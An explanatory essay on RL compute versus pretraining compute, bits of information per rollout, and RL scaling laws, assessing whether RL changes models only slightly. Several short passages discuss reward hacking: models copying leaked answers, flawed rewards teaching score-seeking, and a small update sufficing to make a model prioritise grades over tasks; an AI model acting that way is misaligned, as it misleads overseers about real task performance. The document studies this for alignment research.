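OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 with a chart of its score rising as RL compute grew, but left the numbers off the compute axis. Outsiders have roughly estimated that o1's RL used about 1% as much compute as pretraining. At the launch of o3 in April 2025, OpenAI showed a similar chart in which o3's RL compute was about ten times o1's. If the estimate for o1 is right, o3's RL used about 10% as much compute as pretraining.

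In July 2025, xAI's launch video for Grok 4 included a chart showing roughly equal compute for pretraining and RL. DeepSeek's figure, from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025), covers all of post-training, so the share for RL alone is smaller.

| Model | RL compute | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | About 1% of pretraining | Outside estimate |
| o3 (2025) | About 10 times o1's | Disclosed on a chart without amounts |
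| Grok 4 (2025) | About equal to pretraining | Disclosed on a chart without amounts |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | More than 10% of pretraining, for all post-training | Disclosed |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (2026) | $2.6 million | Disclosed in dollars; share of pretraining inferred |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Part of a total below 10²⁶ operations | Disclosed ceiling; no share for RL |

RL compute could grow quickly at first because it started so small. Going from 1% of pretraining compute to 10% raises total training compute by only 9%. The next tenfold increase, to parity with pretraining, raises the total by about 80%, and another tenfold increase multiplies it by 5.5. A company can therefore go from 1% to parity while only about doubling its total compute, but scaling RL much further requires a far larger increase.

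Comparisons of how many tokens o3 and GPT-5 need to reach the same score are consistent with GPT-5 having had about ten times as much RL as o3. OpenAI would then have been using roughly as much compute for RL as for pretraining in 2025, but this inference is fragile because it depends on the estimate for o1. The same hundredfold increase from o1 to GPT-5 gives RL compute equal to 30% of pretraining compute if o1's figure was 0.3%, and 300% if it was 3%.

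### What $2.6 million bought

*MiMo-V2.6* describes one run in much more detail. At each step, Xiaomi's model attempted 1,568 tasks 16 times each, for a total of about 25,000 rollouts. About two-thirds of the tasks were coding. Rollouts were between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens long, far longer than the answers to mathematics problems in earlier recipes. Over 30 steps, the run would have used about 750,000 rollouts, at a cost of roughly $3.50 each.

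| Activity | Share of cost (%) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 43.8 | $1.14 million |
| Updating the model | 43.5 | $1.13 million |
| Grading | 12.7 | $0.33 million |

Grading takes a substantial amount of compute because tests alone don't show how good code is. For most of the coding tasks, Xiaomi used another AI agent as a grader. It examined all 16 attempts together, ranked those that passed the tests, and gave no reward to any that had copied a leaked answer. The grader may offset part of the compute it uses by keeping rollouts shorter. In a smaller comparison using only coding tasks, the Flash model's rollouts lengthened rapidly without this grading and gradually with it.

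During the main run, the Pro model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software development tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. The smaller Flash model's score rose from 48.7 to 65.7, at a cost of $0.9 million. Both models generally used more tokens per task as they improved, so some of the gain probably came from working longer on each task.

However, most of the improvement on this benchmark over Xiaomi's previous generation came before this RL run. The previous model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 19.0, about 39 points below the new model's score when its RL began. By then the new model had gone through pretraining, a short stage of SFT, and mid-training, which included transcripts of agents at work. RL on earlier models may still have contributed indirectly, by helping to produce those transcripts.

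More rollouts also make rare behaviours more likely to appear. InstructGPT's RL went through its 31,000 prompts several times, for 256,000 rollouts in all, so a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per rollout had about a 23% chance of appearing at least once. With 750,000 rollouts, that chance rises to about 53%. The reward won't necessarily favour a behaviour that appears once, but a run of 750,000 rollouts gives less protection against rare behaviours than shorter training did.

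### Operations, GPU-hours and dollars

Researchers usually measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. A common approximation is six operations per parameter for each token the model trains on, and two for each token it generates. MiMo-V2.6-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for any one token, so the estimate should use its 42 billion active parameters rather than its total of 1.02 trillion.

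Xiaomi pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens, which gives

$$6\times(42\times10^9)\times(30\times10^{12})\approx7.6\times10^{24}$$

operations. Thirty steps of RL, at 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens each, add up to 81 to 111 billion tokens. Counting both generation and training, that comes to

$$(6+2)\times(42\times10^9)\times(81\text{ to }111)\times10^9\approx(2.7\text{ to }3.7)\times10^{22}$$

operations, or about 0.4% to 0.5% of pretraining.

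This estimate leaves out grading, rollouts that Xiaomi generated and then discarded, and the extra compute needed for very long contexts. Including these might double the estimate. It also leaves out mid-training, which would lower RL's share of the total. If the run went beyond the 30 steps on the timeline, RL's share would be higher.

The same RL run is much larger relative to pretraining when measured in dollars instead of operations. Denain and Wu convert operations to dollars by assuming that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a GPU's peak speed. Pretraining MiMo-V2.6-Pro would have cost between $9 million and $43 million at their range of prices on the H800, the chip they take as standard. The $2.6 million for RL is 6% to 29% of that. Xiaomi's actual hardware and prices may differ, but probably not by enough to close the more than tenfold gap between the two measures.

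The gap exists because RL uses hardware less efficiently. In pretraining, a GPU processes all the tokens of a passage at once, but in a rollout the model must produce each token before starting the next, so processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. An agent also waits for its tools to respond, and a few very long rollouts can hold up a whole batch. Xiaomi reduced the delay from long rollouts by pausing unfinished ones when a batch was ready and resuming them later.

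Xiaomi's cost breakdown shows some of this inefficiency. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, yet generating the rollouts cost as much as updating the model. If Xiaomi had trained on every rollout, generation would have been about a third as efficient as training. The true difference is smaller because Xiaomi discarded groups whose attempts all passed or all failed.

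Nobody outside the companies knows precisely how efficient RL is. Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% of peak speed in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. If pretraining runs at 25% and RL at 5%, a company that spends $10 million on each performs five times as many operations in pretraining. A claim that RL has "matched" pretraining could therefore be true of spending even if RL used far fewer operations.

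GPU-hours are roughly proportional to cost when a company rents the same type of chip throughout. They are less useful when it generates rollouts on cheaper or older chips than it uses for training. Counts of operations aren't a uniform measure either, because the same chip performs 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones, and it isn't always clear which kind a published total includes.

No unit for measuring RL compute is clearly the right one for the argument that RL changes a model only slightly. Spending in dollars reflects how much a developer values RL, and the number of operations measures the computation used to train and sample from the model. Neither measures how much the model learned, and RL extracts far less information per operation than pretraining does.

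### Experiments outside the final run

A model's final training run also accounts for a minority of what its developer spends on compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

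Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video models, and falls to about 12% if the final runs for those models are left out. The final runs' share of computing operations was probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use hardware less efficiently.

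Xiaomi's $2.6 million likewise covers a single run. Its engineers also compared two RL runs of the Pro model that differed only in whether the router, the part of the network that chooses which experts handle each token, was frozen. With a trainable router, the load on the experts became badly unbalanced within 20 steps. At the main run's average of $87,000 per step, 20 steps would have cost another $1.7 million.

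This helps to explain how RL can be a small part of one model's training and a large part of a company's compute. Suppose a company spends $100 million on research, including $10 million on a final run in which RL costs $1 million. RL is 10% of the final run, but if half of the other $90 million goes to RL experiments, RL is 46% of the company's total. Lambert's chart put post-training and RL at an estimated 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in late 2026. That is a share of company compute, so it can't establish that RL is half of the compute used to train any one of their models.

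RL's share of the compute used to train a single model is more relevant to the small-update argument, because experiments on other copies don't change the released weights. But that share can be hard to define when releases build on each other. If a developer builds three successive releases on one base model, each adding RL equal to 10% of pretraining compute, the third has had 30%, even though the developer reports 10% for each. Something like this already happens with SWE-2, a coding model whose RL started from a model that had already been through RL. Developers may also resume pretraining between releases, which adds to the pretraining compute in the ratio.

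### What Anthropic disclosed

Closed companies rarely publish such figures, and the most informative recent ones came out of a dispute about how to slow AI development safely. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied for the company on December 4 with its own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

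Citing the same post, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of the models used considerably less compute. The forum user backslashN reports in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that McCandlish also clarified that the total includes post-training and RL.

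The disclosure puts an upper bound on the amount of RL compute in those models but not on its share of the total. A model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pretraining and very little RL would fit the disclosure, and so would one with 4 × 10²⁵ of each. The bound is also very high compared with open models, at roughly 3,000 times the estimate for Xiaomi's RL run. It may not apply to Anthropic's largest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more.

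The disclosure does show how unreliable outside estimates have been. Nesov had guessed that pretraining for the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but lowered this after reading Anthropic's statement. Any estimate of RL's share that used the old pretraining figure would have been too low by the same factor as his reduction. In a correction quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic had already told the writer Ethan Mollick in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

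Kaplan's post also gives evidence of how much can change after pretraining. It compares pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the numbers.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
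| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so their losses aren't comparable. Among OpenAI's models, though, o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o with almost identical pretraining loss, while GPT-4.5's better pretraining added only 10 points. If RL really added about 1% to o1's training compute, a tiny share of the compute produced the larger gain. Some of that gain comes from the time o1 spends reasoning before it answers, which training compute doesn't include.

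This weakens the second premise of the small-update argument in a way that compute shares alone don't. RL may still be a small part of training for many models, as the premise says, and yet greatly change what they can do. The capability scores don't measure dispositions, but they are a reason not to assume that RL has a small effect because it uses little compute.

Radar Digital reports that the evaluation organisation METR estimates OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. If some of the faster drop came from more pretraining compute, RL's share of training compute could have fallen even as the amount of RL grew.

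Kaplan expects that a limit on pretraining alone would raise RL's share of compute, because companies would apply heavier RL to smaller base models. They might also move next-token prediction into the RL stage, which would make it harder to separate the compute used for each. Kaplan thinks heavier RL is riskier. Anthropic trains in thousands of RL environments, and a flaw in the rewards of even one can teach a model to pursue scores for their own sake.

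In support, Kaplan compared four Claude models that entered post-training at about the same time. In automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, which fits the view that pretraining is more trustworthy than RL. But the comparison didn't vary the amount of RL, and 机器之心 reports that Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested.

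## Does more compute mean a bigger change?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that RL teaches a model very little for each operation it uses, which would make RL's growing share of compute matter less. His essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), gives good evidence that RL adds little knowledge. It gives much weaker evidence that RL changes behaviour only slightly, because a few bits of information can switch a behaviour on and random noise can also change a model.

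### Bits per attempt

In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most the model could learn from a single token. A partly trained model already predicts most tokens fairly well, so Ord estimates that it learns about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, a whole attempt provides at most one bit of information. Ord assumes that an attempt took more than 10,000 tokens for reasoning models of o1's generation, and about a million for the hardest agent tasks of 2025. With million-token attempts, RL provides roughly a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining.

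An attempt provides a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. With a success rate of $p$, the average information is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%, because a result that was nearly certain in advance teaches little. (Partial credit and other richer feedback can raise the limit.)

Suppose a run has 2,000 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 rollouts per problem. The reward gives about 16.4 million pass-or-fail results, each worth at most one bit, for a total of about 2 megabytes. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. By Ord's rough figures, GPT-4's pretraining offered 3 bits for each of 10 trillion tokens, or almost 4 terabytes, which is nearly two million times as much as the RL run.

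Anyone with the starting model, the problems, the training code and its random seeds could reproduce the final model from a 2-megabyte file of rewards, provided the hardware always computed the same results. The rewards determine which of the possible final models the run produces, but the size of the file doesn't limit how far that model can be from the starting model.

Ord guesses that RL produces narrow but deep abilities. His examples are DeepMind's agents for Atari games and Go, which became far better than people at the games they trained on. He doesn't claim that a model stays close to where it started. He also points out that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of the information in pretraining text is about things like the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

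### How a few bits can change a lot

Picking one possibility out of a million takes only about 20 bits, which equals the 13.8 nats of KL divergence needed to turn a one-in-a-million response into one the model always gives. If training used every bit perfectly, 2 megabytes would be enough to make about 800,000 such choices. Real training is far less efficient, but it could waste most of those bits and still make many such choices.

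A few bits can change a model's behavior a lot because the model already learned the complicated part in pretraining. The model in the earlier example already knew French, so training only had to make it answer in French.

Morris and colleagues, who trained a model by adjusting only 13 numbers, also tried adjusting just one. This 16-bit change raised accuracy on school-level math problems by about 4%. Larger models needed smaller updates to get most of the available gain, so the information needed to change a behaviour may fall as models become more capable. Morris and colleagues suggest that RL needs so little capacity because its useful signal is easy to separate from noise. Over many fresh attempts, features that help the model succeed repeatedly coincide with reward, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

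Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* used the same count of bits to predict that low-rank adaptation (LoRA) would have enough capacity for RL. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. If RL supplies so little information, even the smallest add-on should have room for it. In RL on mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B, add-ons with about 3 million parameters in total did as well as training all the weights.

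| Training | Pass-or-fail results | Most information available |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' run on the MATH problem set | 320,000 | 40 kilobytes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 0.7 megabytes |
| The 2,000-step example | 16.4 million | 2 megabytes |
| Pretraining on 10 trillion tokens, at 3 bits each | None | About 4 terabytes |

These experiments support Ord's premise that RL supplies little information, but they also show that a model can change a lot with little information. In a larger experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base, and the model learned to backtrack, check its work and reason at greater length, whether they trained an add-on or the whole network. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score rose about fivefold during training that supplied less than a megabyte of rewards.

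### Movement without information

RL can also move a model in ways unrelated to what the reward measures. Each update strengthens every token in a successful rollout, including wording that made no difference to the result. These accidental changes only partly cancel over many updates. If a weight moved in a random direction at every step, its typical distance from the start would grow with the square root of the number of steps. At RL's typical learning rate, 10,000 random steps would move it by about 0.0003, a hundredth as far as 10,000 steps in one direction. Noise therefore moves a model slowly, but the limit on information doesn't restrict this movement.

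Random rewards are a direct test because they contain no information about which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of math problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

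Researchers disagree about why this happened. One explanation is that the test problems were already in Qwen's training data. Qwen could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The later training may therefore have brought out answers it had memorised.

Another explanation is clipping, which restricts increases for unlikely tokens much more than for likely ones. The updates from random rewards then don't average out, and responses that were already common become more common. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites other experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made reasoning worse. The dispute is mainly about whether and why the change helps. The model also changes when its reasoning gets worse, and whether it improves or declines, it could not have learned from random rewards which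 answers were right.

Habits that don't affect the reward can also drift. Models trained on mathematics usually learn to put the final answer in a box so that a program can find it. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) used a checker that also accepted unboxed answers, and some models stopped using the box. This happened mainly in long or fast training, such as runs with twice the budget or twice the learning rate. Two Qwen3-4B runs ended with accuracies of 16.5% and 7.7% under a strict checker that required the box, while their accuracy under the usual checker stayed high. Those two runs also had a reward term for length, which may have encouraged the change. Training with the strict checker removed the drift without lowering accuracy.

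### Returns on RL compute

In a second essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord connects the small amount of information models gain from RL to its poor returns on compute. The evidence comes mainly from OpenAI's launch charts. When OpenAI increased o1's RL compute 100-fold, its AIME score rose from about 33% to 66%. When it instead gave the model 100 times as much compute to answer, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. At those rates, RL compute would have to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times as much answering compute. On a chart for o3, the score similarly rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

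Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much RL compute. He concludes that gains that take relatively little compute will run out soon after RL reaches the scale of pretraining.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to this second essay, not to the count of bits. Much of it argues that the cost of using a model of a given ability falls quickly, perhaps by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. On RL, Epoch finds the data too limited to support the 10,000-fold figure. The slopes come from a few points on charts without compute figures, although Ord found a version of the o1 chart with relative amounts marked. Epoch also expects better algorithms and training tasks to have raised the returns since o1. It cites a study in which one recipe improved more than twice as much as GRPO for each tenfold increase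 in compute.

Epoch's criticism is reasonable, and OpenAI's charts are weak support for any precise rate. But neither side's conclusion is enough to support the small-update argument. Even if the next tenfold increase in RL compute raises scores only a little, the model may still change a good deal in other ways. In Ord's own account, very little RL compute also produced a large change. He estimates that RL added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, yet he credits it with letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet make good use of about 30 times as many reasoning tokens as its predecessor.

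### ScaleRL and the ceiling on reward

The study Epoch cites is the largest published test of how RL scales. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing recipes, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, which has no KL penalty. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from the training set, and fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

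$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the compute used, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The model has made half its total gain when $C$ reaches $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $B$ is 2, roughly the value for ScaleRL, the model has made 90% of its gain at three times $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ and 99% at ten times.

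The team tested the curve by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicting the next 50,000. The pass rate followed the prediction closely through all 7,400 steps. In a comparison of recipes, ScaleRL's fitted ceiling was 61%, with a margin of about 2 points between repeated runs.

The ceiling depends heavily on the training recipe, so the pretrained model alone doesn't determine it. In one comparison, calculating the network's final layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model also raised it. Many other choices mainly affected how fast a run approached its ceiling.

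A ceiling on reward limits one source of change, because problems that the model always solves or always fails produce no updates. But with an average pass rate of 61%, the model could still solve many problems on some attempts and fail them on others. A model can also change without changing its pass rate. For example, it could switch from using two methods equally to using one of them 99% of the time.

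Extra compute in these experiments also meant more passes over the same problems. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a study of interactive agents, reports that repeated training on a small pool of tasks makes policies drift.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in RL training, describes runs that appear to succeed because the reward rises steadily. Meanwhile, the KL divergence from the starting model grows without limit, and scores on held-out problems fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. The guide recommends a fixed reference and a KL coefficient of at least 0.001. That minimum may be too low, since a coefficient of 0.001 made almost no difference in the experiment by Zavidnyi and colleagues.

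Reward and drift are more closely linked when a penalty restrains the model. *FABSVer* (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems and check their own answers. With a fixed reference model, KL divergence stopped growing late in training and the reward rose more slowly. Resetting the reference every 273 steps let the model keep changing, and its reward rose further. In a recipe with no penalty, such as ScaleRL, a reward that levels off is weak evidence that the model has stopped changing.

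### Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

A developer also has to decide how to divide compute between the training stages. Testing many divisions on large language models would be very expensive, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess. The team trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, the models trained with GRPO on puzzles, earning a reward only if every move in the solution was right. The team tested 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

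They summarised the results in a joint scaling law:

$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C_{\mathrm{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

$R$ is the share of puzzles solved on one attempt, $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens. The first term, $f(L)$, is the expected score after a reference amount of RL, $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The factor $g(N,T)$ is the gain from each further tenfold increase in RL compute. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models that had seen more games improved faster. Pretraining therefore partly determines how much RL achieves.

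The best share of compute for RL increased with the total compute budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%. The team used the fitted law to compare model sizes and estimated the best share at about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for one with 680 million. These shares are for solving a puzzle in a single attempt. For solving it at least once in 16 attempts, more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

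These budgets were at most about 10²¹ operations, thousands of times smaller than those of large commercial models, so the percentages may not carry over. The trend still counts against an argument that relies on RL staying small. If it holds at larger scales, developers who want the best single-attempt performance should give RL a larger share of compute as their budgets grow. Shen and colleagues also found that pretraining predicted the results of RL in a similar way for a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, but they didn't work out the best division of compute for that model.

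Each chess position has a limited number of legal moves, so the team could also measure how RL changed the probability of each one. If RL had only made the model more confident in its existing preferences, raising all the old probabilities to the same power would have reproduced the new ones. Doing so matched the new probabilities only moderately well, and the best power varied widely between positions.

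The same amount of RL compute changed the model in different ways depending on the puzzle. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard ones, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move. A move just below 5% would still appear at least once in about 56% of groups of 16 attempts, so many of the moves RL promoted may have been uncommon rather than new.

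*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also finds that earlier stages matter. In its simplified model of training, a period of supervised fine-tuning raises the level RL eventually reaches. RL also makes almost no progress at first and then progresses rapidly, so equal amounts of compute can produce very unequal changes at different points in a run.

### Where the scaling laws disagree

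The chess law has no ceiling, whereas the ScaleRL curve levels off. This is mostly because they cover different ranges of compute, and the middle of an S-shaped curve looks like a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both forms to the first 200 steps of two runs with Qwen3-14B-Base and found them almost indistinguishable. They then trained to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A run on mathematics kept closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code began to level off.

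Predictions were reliable for mathematics and less so for code and planning, perhaps because the code and planning tests differed more from the training problems. ScaleRL's successful forecast was for problems from the same set as its training data. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma models the same mathematics training, and their scores on many unrelated tasks moved in opposite directions. The amount of RL a model has had is therefore a poor predictor of the training's side effects.

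Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, studied agents that learned two video games without any language pretraining. The agents' average game scores didn't improve smoothly enough to predict. The team then gave each agent an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how often it outscored other agents, and used these ratings to make good forecasts for training runs up to 100 times larger. In one game, the best model size didn't grow steadily with compute, and the team argues that scaling laws won't exist for every environment. Whether a curve looks smooth can therefore depend on how researchers measure performance, and even a smooth curve can hide irregular changes.

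*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide RL compute. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off, and in one set of tests 2,048 rollouts did no better than 512. Khatri and colleagues had found that this number hardly mattered, but they tested only 8 to 32 rollouts and kept the total batch size fixed. Cheng, Xie and colleagues expect such limits whenever the base model and the problems stay the same, which isn't the case for a developer who keeps adding harder problems.

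### What survives of the premise

The premise that RL is a small part of training is most defensible when training is measured by the information it supplies. Even a long run with pass-or-fail rewards supplies only a few megabytes, so most of a model's facts, language and concepts must still come from pretraining or from supervised training on other text. A few megabytes is also too little to specify a detailed new character from scratch.

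Some newer models use more compute for RL and others don't, and the chess results suggest that the best share for RL rises with the total compute budget. We can't infer a bigger change in the model from either the compute spent on RL or the information RL provides. More RL often moves a model further from its pretrained self, but the distance also depends on the learning rate, the training problems and whatever the reward doesn't check.

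The small-update argument depends on the claim about change because the argument concerns dispositions. A disposition may take very little information to specify if the model already has the concepts involved. For example, a model trained on a lot of text about tests and grading may need only a small update to start prioritizing the grade over the task.

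## Does long training teach reasoning the base model lacked?

The small-update argument also depends on RL selecting among behaviours a model already learned from text. The best-known support comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They found that RL-trained models beat their base models when each gets one attempt at a problem, but that the base models overtake them when each gets tens or hundreds. They concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new ways to reason. The work was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and researchers have argued about the result since.

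People often conflate three claims about RL: that it makes solutions the model already knows more likely, that it combines known skills into new procedures, and that it teaches skills for which the model had no basis. There is plenty of evidence for the first claim. Evidence for the second comes mostly from small controlled tasks, and there is almost none for the third. But making known solutions more likely can be enough to move a model far from its pretrained behavior.

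### How base models catch up

Yue and colleagues found similar patterns when they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, and other models on code and on problems that included images. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a base model could solve almost all the problems that its RL-trained version could. In the team's own training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

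Accuracy can rise while coverage falls because RL concentrates a model's successes on fewer problems. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt. With 256 attempts per problem, it solves about 99 of them. If RL produces a model that always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40, it scores 60% with any number of attempts. That is far above the base model's 2% with one attempt but far below its 99% with 256.

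That run had no KL penalty. Adding one with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This weak penalty therefore didn't preserve the base model's range of solutions, although ProRL credits its own KL penalty with preserving entropy.

A fall in pass@k doesn't rule out new successes, because it reflects only the net change. A model may start solving some problems and stop solving a larger number, as ProRL's model did.

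### What pass@k can miss

A model can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning, and more attempts make this more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand. They could clearly judge the solutions to six AIME problems that the base model rarely solved, and for five of these the model had produced at least one correct line of reasoning.

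*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted a correct answer only if another language model also judged the reasoning correct. By that measure, DAPO's RL-trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues, who counted only final answers, had found that the base model overtook DAPO's as attempts increased. Lucky guesses therefore probably explain part of the base model's catching up on AIME. They are a poor explanation for why base models also caught up on code, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

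The number of attempts is also finite, as in ProRL's counts, so repeated failure can't show that a model's success rate is zero. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts, even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct proof. Saying that a base model "lacked" a solution therefore means only that it didn't find one in the attempts it was given.

Yue and colleagues also used perplexity to check whether the base model was already likely to produce the RL model's reasoning. On two AIME problems, the RL model's responses were about as predictable to the base model as the most predictable of its own. But perplexity averages over all of a response's tokens. A single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 3,000-token response by less than half a percent, so this test could easily miss a rare but decisive step.

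Other tests use problems that are too easy to reveal a new ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines 29 school-level problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The pre-RL model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But it already solved them 23.5% of the time on average, and had failed the original test only because that test used its single most likely response.

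### How far selection can move a model

Suppose a base model solves a problem with probability $p$, and RL makes it succeed every time without changing the proportions among its correct responses. Each correct response becomes $1/p$ times as likely and every wrong one disappears, so the divergence from the base model is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_{y\ \mathrm{correct}}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{p}\,\ln\frac{1}{p}=-\ln p.$$

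This is pure selection, and it is the always-correct policy closest to the base model, as described in the discussion of RL's Razor. Its divergence from the base model is 1.4 nats if the base model succeeds 23.5% of the time, 4.2 nats if it succeeds once in 64 attempts, and 13.8 nats if it succeeds once in a million.

So even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right about reasoning, the small-update argument could still fail. Knowing that the base model could already do something is much less reassuring if it did it one time in a million than if it did it often, because a model trained on a vast range of human writing gives some probability to almost any kind of behaviour.

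RL can't make the largest of these jumps directly, because the model has to sample a success before RL can reinforce it. The model has to make smaller gains first, such as by learning from easier problems that share some of the same steps.

### Reweighting known solutions

In short runs on easy problems, much of RL's effect is on presentation. Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. They trained one autoencoder on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at 13 points during RL, so they could follow the same components throughout. RL most strengthened the components that responded to arithmetic operators, breaks between steps and the symbols around formulas. The components it weakened responded more to the objects and units in the problem.

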